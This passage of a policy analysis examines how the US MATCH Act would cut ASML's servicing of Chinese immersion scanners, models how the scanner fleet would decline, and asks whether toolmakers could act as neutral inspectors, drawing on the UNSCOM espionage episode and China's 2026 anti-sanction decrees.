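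SMIC lost American engineers under the same rules, and less than a year later Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor. In May 2025 SMIC told investors that a mishap during annual maintenance had hurt its yields. The company didn't name the tools involved or blame the loss of foreign support, so the episode can't establish what happens to an unserviced scanner, though it does show how hard it would be for an outsider to attribute a fall in yield to one cause.

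Russian fabs offer a closer test of how scanners fare without their maker's support. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western companies stopped supporting fabs such as Mikron's, near Moscow, which makes chips of 90 nm and larger on old equipment. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2024 that Russian chipmakers were still getting parts for old ASML machines through Chinese intermediaries. In 2025 a Rotterdam court convicted a Russian former ASML employee of passing on confidential chipmaking information. Mikron has continued to make chips, but there are no reliable public figures for its yields or for how many of its scanners still run. Its machines are also much simpler than an NXT:1980i, and it has been able to get parts from China. Chinese fabs would have no similar foreign source if ASML ended all support for China.

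No publicly documented fab has run immersion scanners for years without any help from ASML. The MATCH Act would be the first large trial.

### What the MATCH Act would do to servicing

American toolmakers already need licences to support advanced Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act's sponsors want Dutch and Japanese companies to face the same restrictions, which the United States would impose if their governments did not. As introduced on 2 April, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, US agencies must require a licence for all servicing of covered items at listed fabs and review applications under a "policy of denial".

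American law can apply to repairs by ASML, a Dutch company, because its scanners contain American parts. The bill covers foreign machines with any controlled American content, instead of the usual threshold of 25%. ASML's light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California, so a scanner with a Cymer laser would easily qualify.

The bill defines servicing as almost anything a maker does for a machine after selling it, "whether in-person or remote". The definition includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. ASML could not send an engineer or tell the fab's own engineers by phone how to fix a fault.

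Listed fabs include any that SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong has ever owned or controlled, so selling a fab to a new company would not restore its service. Fabs belonging to Chinese toolmakers are also covered. Existing fabs owned by foreign companies, such as Samsung and TSMC, are exempt as long as they remain foreign-owned. A separate countrywide rule applies the policy of denial to servicing any immersion scanner elsewhere in China. Together the two rules would cover nearly all of the 343 machines in the CTS count.

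A House committee then softened the bill. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (US House of Representatives, 2026) still requires a licence for servicing, but the licensing clause no longer requires officials to refuse applications. A later clause requires the agencies to certify every year that they review service applications "under the same standard" as exports, which face a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department could read these clauses as a near-ban or as permission to approve some repairs.

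According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate proposal keeps the stricter rule on repairs, but the Commerce Department would have to act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would seriously harm national security.

| | House bill as introduced | House committee text | Senate proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
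| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no explicit policy in the main clause | Licence, with a policy of denial |

Both House texts would expire after five years.

### The defence bill

By early December 2026 Congress had not decided whether to pass the MATCH Act. Its sponsors were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which the Hindustan Times notes almost always passes.

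The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the softer text by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to an opinion piece, Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. In June the sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a similar version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the House's defence bill. In late November a spokeswoman for Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor in the Senate, told The Epoch Times that his office expected the act to be in the defence bill.

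The defence bill has had an unusually difficult year. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked another version over the war with Iran, according to Texas Public Radio's *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (2026). Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that in early December the two chambers were in final negotiations and party leaders were considering combining the bill with a government funding bill.

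The Netherlands has lobbied hard against the act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government called the act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the act. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

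IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. That argument serves ASML's interests, but the company also knows better than most how much Chinese fabs rely on it.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the bill's biggest change as a transfer of authority from the executive to Congress. If a president later wanted to offer China repairs in return for inspections, the law might require officials to refuse the licences. The House texts let agencies relax controls when an ally adopts matching ones, but have no equivalent provision for China accepting inspections.

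### The claim that yields fall within 12 to 18 months

According to some accounts of the debate, yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help. No known published test or maintenance record supports that range. Fedasiuk and Torres make a detailed case for cutting service but don't predict when yields would fall. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says only that Huawei's existing fleet could become obsolete within a few years.

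In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government was likely to let some of ASML's licences for servicing machines in China lapse at the end of that year, which could leave some of the machines unusable as early as 2025. That forecast has not been tested either, because ASML was still servicing immersion scanners in China in 2026, according to Fedasiuk and Torres.

Two calculations are consistent with the range of 12 to 18 months. If scanners need specialised maintenance every six months, a fab would miss two or three visits in that time. The estimate above for a laser chamber rated at 60 billion pulses is 16 months. But both calculations assume that the fab has no spare chambers and nobody else who can do the work.

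Chinese fabs would have plenty of time to buy spares. With extensions, the House and Senate deadlines allow eight to ten months between the act becoming law and the new controls, and fabs have known about the bill since April 2026. The House texts warn that China could use an extension to stockpile equipment. But a full stockpile of consumable parts would be large. The laser in an immersion scanner usually has two chambers, so if each lasted 60 billion pulses, 343 scanners would use about 520 chambers a year. Fluorine attacks the inside of a chamber once it is in use, but unused chambers should keep for much longer.

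Labour may be less of a bottleneck than parts. ASML already trains customers' engineers, and the refits of 2025 suggest that other companies in China can replace the wafer stage of an NXT scanner. A ban would also leave ASML's Chinese staff with little to do. The lithography specialist @lithos_graphein told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the new Chinese maker, which could hire those staff, take the scanners apart and mine them for data. This is one pseudonymous expert's prediction, but it fits reports that former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen prototype.

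Aishengna would also have a strong reason to make replacement parts. It needs lasers, stages and immersion hoods for its own scanners, and could adapt some of them to ASML's machines. Projection lenses would be the hardest to replace, but they wear out slowly, so a Chinese company could keep many scanners working for years before it learned to make them.

### Stripping some scanners to repair others

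Even if nobody could buy or make new parts, owners could take parts from other scanners. Suppose five identical machines have each lost a different main module. Engineers can strip one machine and use its four good modules to repair the others, so the fleet loses only one machine to the five breakdowns.

The same reasoning works for a larger fleet. Let f be the average number of failures per machine each year in parts that nobody can buy, and let k be the number of kinds of part, with failures spread evenly among them. In a fleet of N machines, N × f/k parts of each kind fail every year. The number of machines that can still run equals the number of good parts of the scarcest kind, so the fleet shrinks by a fraction f/k. After t years,

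N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f/k)^t

where N₀ is the number of machines at the start. The table applies this to the 343 immersion scanners in the CTS count. All the failure rates are assumptions, since ASML doesn't publish them. The last row shows what would happen if owners shared no parts and every machine stopped for good at its first failure, with failures occurring at random.

| Assumption | Loss in a year | Time to halve | Machines left after five years |
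| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = 0.2, k = 5 | 4% | 17 years | 280 |
| f = 0.5, k = 5 | 10% | 6.6 years | 203 |
| f = 1, k = 5 | 20% | 3.1 years | 112 |
| f = 1, with half of all failures in one kind of part | 50% | 1 year | 11 |
| f = 1, no sharing of parts | 63% | 8 months | 2 |

The fourth row is the most important for anyone who hopes that a ban will work quickly, because the ban's effect could depend heavily on whether one Chinese company can make laser chambers. If half of all failures are in laser chambers, stripping other machines for parts helps much less, because every stripped laser is worn too. A Chinese supplier of chambers would remove those failures and leave f = 0.5 spread over the other parts. If four kinds of part remained, the yearly loss would drop from 50% to 12.5%.

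Spare parts would delay the decline. With f = 1 and k = 5, the fleet would need about 69 parts of each kind in the first year, so a stock of 100 of each would postpone the first loss by about 17 months. New Chinese scanners would also limit how far the fleet shrank. If Aishengna delivered 20 usable machines a year, as it plans for 2027, the fleet would settle at about 100 machines if it lost 20% a year, or about 200 if it lost 10%.

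The real decline could be faster than the model predicts for several reasons. The failure rate will probably rise as machines age. SMIC and CXMT may be reluctant to share parts, and a module from one type of scanner may not fit another, although about 270 of the 343 scanners are NXT:1980i machines. Engineers might also damage parts while moving them. The model counts only whether machines can run, so it leaves out yield lost on those that run but print badly.

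A smaller fleet could still make many AI chips. By the earlier estimates, between eight and 40 immersion scanners could have printed all of Huawei's accelerators for 2025. A fleet of 343 would take almost ten years to shrink to 40 with f = 1 and k = 5, and about 20 years with f = 0.5. China would first have to close many of the lines that make ordinary chips, which would be very expensive, but a government that cared most about AI could choose to do it.

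### Denial or observation

Cutting service would also end most of ASML's access to information about Chinese scanners. Engineers would no longer visit, and fabs would have no reason to return old parts. The remote link would probably end too, because ASML could not lawfully use it to diagnose faults at listed fabs. Because foreign-owned fabs would be exempt, ASML would still know a lot about Samsung's and TSMC's machines in China but little about SMIC's, which matter far more to an agreement.

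Stripping scanners for parts would make the remaining records less reliable. If each of the 343 scanners had one failure in the first year, and failures were spread evenly over five kinds of part, engineers would strip about 69 machines and move about 270 modules. Under the register described earlier, the fab and whoever did the work would both report each move. After a ban, both would usually be Chinese companies, and no foreign maker would be there to contradict a false report. Even an honest fab would have dozens of half-empty machines, so a dishonest fab could easily hide a missing lens.

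Outsiders would also become less certain how many scanners still worked. After three years, the formula gives about 304 working scanners at f = 0.2 and 176 at f = 1, so a government that didn't know which rate was right would be unsure about almost 130 machines. Inspectors could still count the frames and read their serial numbers, but to find out which machines could print, they would have to test them or examine their modules.

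A government that expects no agreement with China may reasonably accept this. It wants fewer Chinese chips, and a shrinking fleet helps even if nobody can measure it precisely. If the same government later wants an agreement, it will start with older records and fewer foreign engineers who know the machines. It will also have less to offer, since Chinese fabs that have survived several years without ASML's help will value it less.

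Conditional service would keep more of both benefits. ASML could keep replacing laser chambers and other worn parts in scanners that inspectors had checked, while refusing upgrades that improved overlay or speed. Chambers last eight to 16 months, so an engineer would visit each scanner at least that often. If a fab refused an inspection, ASML could withhold the next chamber, and the scanner would stop within about the same period unless the fab had a spare. To keep this leverage, ASML would have to deliver chambers only as they were needed and collect the old ones, so that fabs couldn't stockpile them. The House committee's text might allow such licences, but the policy of denial in the original bill and the Senate proposal would rule them out unless Congress added an exception for scanners under inspection.

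## Whether a toolmaker can be a neutral inspector: Iraq and ASML

If ASML withheld laser chambers from fabs that refused inspections, it would be repairing scanners, reporting on them and punishing their owners. Chinese fabs that suspected ASML's engineers of also working for the US government would have good reason to keep them out. Iraq accused United Nations weapons inspectors of this in the 1990s, and American officials confirmed part of the accusation in 1999.

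### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. They also lent equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, says this help led to a strong perception that the United States influenced the inspectors.

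UNSCOM's leaders knew about one of the two eavesdropping operations that newspapers later reported. Lippman and Gellman (1999) wrote in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors had secretly installed equipment that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. These forces both hid weapons from the inspectors and protected the regime. Washington gave UNSCOM the material about weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

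UNSCOM's chairmen said they knew nothing of the other operation, which used UNSCOM's cameras. The cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives. He wrote that they hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept Iraqi army communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

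The evidence for this second operation is weaker. Gellman cited documents as well as anonymous officials, but the US government would not confirm his account. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when U-2s flew over.

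If Gellman was right, the relay stations are the more troubling precedent for ASML, because UNSCOM's leaders didn't have to be involved. The technicians had a legitimate reason to enter sites, bring in electronics and come back for maintenance, as ASML's engineers do in fabs. ASML's management could be honest and still employ an engineer who worked for American, Dutch or Chinese intelligence.

### Almost four years without inspectors

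Iraq had already ended inspections when the first newspaper reports appeared on 6 January 1999. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes.

The spying reports therefore didn't end UNSCOM's access, but they made it harder to restore. Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence, and had banned American inspectors for a time. It could now point to an American admission. The January reports also said information obtained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for the December strikes.

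Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said he had "only rumours" but that the charges, if true, would damage disarmament work "in Iraq and elsewhere" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). In February UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, announced that he would not seek another term. Russia called for the commission to be abolished, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

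That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to a United Nations press release (1999). Inspectors did not return to Iraq until 27 November 2002. It is hard to say how much of that delay the spying caused, because Iraq also wanted an end to economic sanctions before it would discuss the inspectors' return. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had worked on banned missiles while the inspectors were away.

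UNMOVIC's design drew on advice from a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim. The panel's report, Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, called for a "clear United Nations identity" and said governments should give inspectors intelligence without receiving any in return. The United Nations (2000) wrote these ideas into UNMOVIC's organisational plan.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
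| --- | --- | --- |
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The UN, under a rule against taking instructions from any government |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | From governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Intelligence | In practice, went both ways | Came in through one office, and none went out |
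| Fieldwork and analysis | The same experts did both | Separate divisions |

The changes meant that UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own experts, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best. UNMOVIC still relied on American and French aircraft for some of its pictures, and it had little time to find out whether Iraq would trust it more than UNSCOM. It carried out 731 inspections in under four months, then left shortly before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

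### ASML and its governments

ASML depends on three governments that disagree about its business in China. It needs Dutch export licences and is exposed to American export law. It also has staff in China, and Beijing can encourage its customers there to buy elsewhere. According to IO+, the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue at risk in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, though total sales there are far larger.

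In November 2025 a new Dutch book about ASML led to reports that the company's management had offered the US government information about its Chinese customers. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". The company also denied knowingly breaking any agreement with the Dutch or American governments, and said it had told the authors before publication that parts of the book were highly inaccurate.

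Outsiders have little to go on beyond the claim and the denial. The denial clearly covers an offer, but not everything ASML might tell a government in the ordinary course of business. Some of that is compulsory, since an export licence application has to name the buyer and the machine. Even a Chinese fab manager who didn't believe the book could worry about what ASML's engineers see, knowing that Washington could badly damage ASML's business and that sharing information would be an easy way for ASML to win Washington's goodwill.

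ASML also has reasons to avoid offending China. In 2018 an American jury found that a company called XTAL had misappropriated ASML's trade secrets. When a Dutch newspaper linked the case to Chinese espionage, ASML (2019) rejected the idea and said "a handful of our own employees based in Silicon Valley" had robbed it. That may well be accurate, but it was also the more convenient explanation for a company with Chinese customers.

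ASML's commercial interests could therefore bias its reports in either direction. It might overlook a missing scanner while negotiating a large order from the fab, or report a trivial discrepancy while seeking favours from the US government. It also competes for repair work, so if Chinese engineers legally fitted a second-hand stage, ASML would gain from describing the job as suspicious.

### China's decrees against foreign sanctions

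In April 2026 China's State Council published two decrees that make ASML's position harder. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) dates Decree 834 to 7 April and Decree 835 to 13 April, and notes that both took effect immediately. Some law firms give dates about a week earlier, which are probably when the premier signed the decrees.

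Under Decree 834, which protects supply chains, foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese firms can face trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). The decree also applies to foreign individuals (Paul Hastings, *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*).

Decree 835 lets Chinese officials identify foreign laws that they consider an improper attempt to govern conduct outside the foreign state's territory, and forbid people to comply with them. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) lists the decree's other tools, including a "Malicious Entity List", claims for damages and administrative penalties. China's commerce ministry has since issued its first order blocking US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering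 foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. If the MATCH Act made ASML stop repairing scanners in China, obeying it could expose the company to Chinese penalties.

The decrees' effect on an engineer who reports a missing scanner would depend on who receives the report, because the decrees were not written for arms-control inspectors. Suppose a Dutch engineer finds a scanner missing, and a US licence condition requires ASML to tell the Commerce Department. Beijing could declare the condition improper and forbid ASML to comply. If ASML then stopped sending parts to the fab, Decree 834 could apply too, and the engineer might lose his visa.

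A report to a treaty body that China had joined would be safer. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes Decree 835 as targeting actions by foreign states that violate international law and harm Chinese interests. A duty that China had accepted by treaty should not fit that description. But Chinese officials would decide whether it did, so the treaty should require China to write an exemption into its own law before the first report is due.

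The exemption would also have to cover Chinese engineers, who are at risk under China's laws on espionage and state secrets, though not under Decree 834's measures against foreigners. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered data related to national security, and officials could decide that this includes a list of the scanners in a fab.

Withholding laser chambers raises a similar problem, because a fab could accuse ASML of disrupting its supplies. The verification body should therefore decide when to suspend service, under a procedure that Chinese law recognises. ASML would then be carrying out a decision that China had helped make, rather than choosing which Chinese customer to punish.

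### Is ASML's help worth the risk?

The strongest reason to use makers as inspectors is that few other people understand the machines. UNMOVIC struggled to hire fermentation experts and missile engineers, and people with direct experience of making biological weapons came from very few countries. Scanner specialists are probably even scarcer, because almost all of them trained at ASML or a few competitors.

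Toolmakers also already have access. ASML's engineers enter Chinese fabs under ordinary service contracts, whereas the United States and China took 19 months to agree on how American officials would visit validated end-users. Reporting would add little work. If each of the 4,100 yearly reports on the immersion scanners in the CTS count took 15 minutes, ASML would spend about 1,000 hours a year on them, a little over half of one full-time job.

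The main risk could be that ASML loses its access to fabs. A fab that stopped trusting ASML could train its own engineers or hire a Chinese repair company, and the fabs with something to hide would have the most reason to switch. The body would then receive reports mostly about honest fabs. It could partly prevent this by imposing the same reporting duty on anyone who services a listed scanner, so that a fab couldn't escape it by changing supplier.

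### Making a partial witness more useful

Five remedies would reduce the risks of relying on toolmakers, but each leaves a problem that the parties would have to solve another way.

| Remedy | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makers supply data, and the body judges it | ASML would be deciding whether its own customers had cheated | ASML could leave out or falsify a report |
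| An international body holds the records | One government could control what the others see | ASML would keep its own copies, which governments could demand |
| Mixed-nationality teams | A whole team could be serving one country | One member could still be a spy |
| Equal duties on Chinese makers | Only foreign companies would have to report, and Chinese-made scanners would escape | A state-owned maker might report only what Beijing allowed |
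| Protection for engineers who report | Engineers would be afraid to tell the truth | A host government could break its promise |

Iraq provides a precedent for using suppliers' data without asking suppliers to judge it. From 1996, Iraq and its foreign suppliers each reported sales of equipment with civilian and military uses to UNSCOM. Inspectors compared the two accounts, then checked the goods on arrival and again once Iraq had installed them. UNMOVIC considered this system an enormous benefit. Iraq also welcomed it, because the system let the country import equipment it needed for legitimate purposes. A Chinese fab might welcome guaranteed parts for a similar reason.

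The body would still have to audit ASML. Suppose engineers make 4,100 visits in a year, and ASML leaves ten of them out of its reports to protect a customer. If auditors choose 400 visits at random from the fabs' gate records and look for the matching reports, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one omission:

1 − (1 − 400/4,100)^10 ≈ 0.64

A fab colluding with ASML would delete the same visits from its gate records, so auditors should also draw samples from parts shipments and engineers' travel expenses, which the fab doesn't control.

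An international body would have to protect its records better than the UN inspectors did. UNMOVIC admits that some documents went missing or were stolen. Both commissions also used encryption that a member state had provided. It was meant to stop Iraq from reading their messages, and the inspectors accepted that more advanced states might be able to read them. In a scanner agreement, the other parties would fear eavesdropping by the United States and China, so the body would need encryption that experts from both countries had examined.

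Even perfect security at the body wouldn't protect the copies ASML needs for repairs. The Netherlands could pass a law against using service records for anything but repairs, but the United States could still demand records held by ASML's American subsidiaries. ASML could reduce this risk by storing the records of Chinese scanners only in the Netherlands and limiting which employees can open them.

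The relay stations in Iraq also suggest a rule for devices that inspectors install, such as those that sign a scanner's pulse counts. UNMOVIC bought most of its equipment instead of borrowing it, but a supplier could still hide something inside. Suppose the body needs 343 signing devices and orders 400. Chinese technicians choose 57 at random, take them apart and throw them away. If an intelligence service has tampered with 20 of the 400, the chance that the technicians open at least one of these is about 95%:

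1 − (1 − 57/400)^20 ≈ 0.95

If it has tampered with only one, the chance falls to 14%. The method would therefore deter a large operation much better than a single bug. Technicians would also have to recognise what they found, and Ekeus's doubts about the hidden antennas show how hard it can be to judge a find afterwards.

Teams of mixed nationality made accusations of bias less convincing in Iraq. UNMOVIC's roster eventually had 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*, and UNMOVIC says that Iraq could not accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. A scanner body could not recruit so widely, because most of its specialists would be former employees of ASML, Nikon, Canon or Chinese toolmakers. It could pair a former engineer from ASML with one from a Chinese toolmaker, and bar both from working for any chip or equipment company for several years afterwards.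 Pairing engineers on ASML's ordinary repair visits would be too expensive, because the second engineer would have no repair to do.

Equal duties would be less equal in practice, because ASML would be reporting on foreign customers, while the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna would probably be reporting mostly on Chinese fabs in which the Chinese government also has an interest. Reports from the companies that make Aishengna's lenses and lasers would help, but many of those companies are likely to be Chinese too. The body's own staff would have to do the checking, because ASML's engineers would see a competitor's designs if they did it.

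Engineers who report would need legal protection, and UN law offers a model. Under a 1946 convention, experts on UN missions have immunity for what they say and write in their work. But immunity depends on the host government respecting it. In the 1980s the UN appointed a Romanian, Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report on human rights and youth, and Romania stopped him from travelling to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that the convention protected him even in his own country, but the opinion didn't get him out of Romania.

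A formal UN role could also make fabs more suspicious of the engineers who come to fix their machines. The body could protect engineers more discreetly by never using their reports as evidence against a fab. Like an intelligence tip, a report of a missing scanner would only prompt a visit, and the body would visit other fabs too so that the visit didn't expose the engineer. Inspectors would base any finding on seeing for themselves that the scanner was gone.
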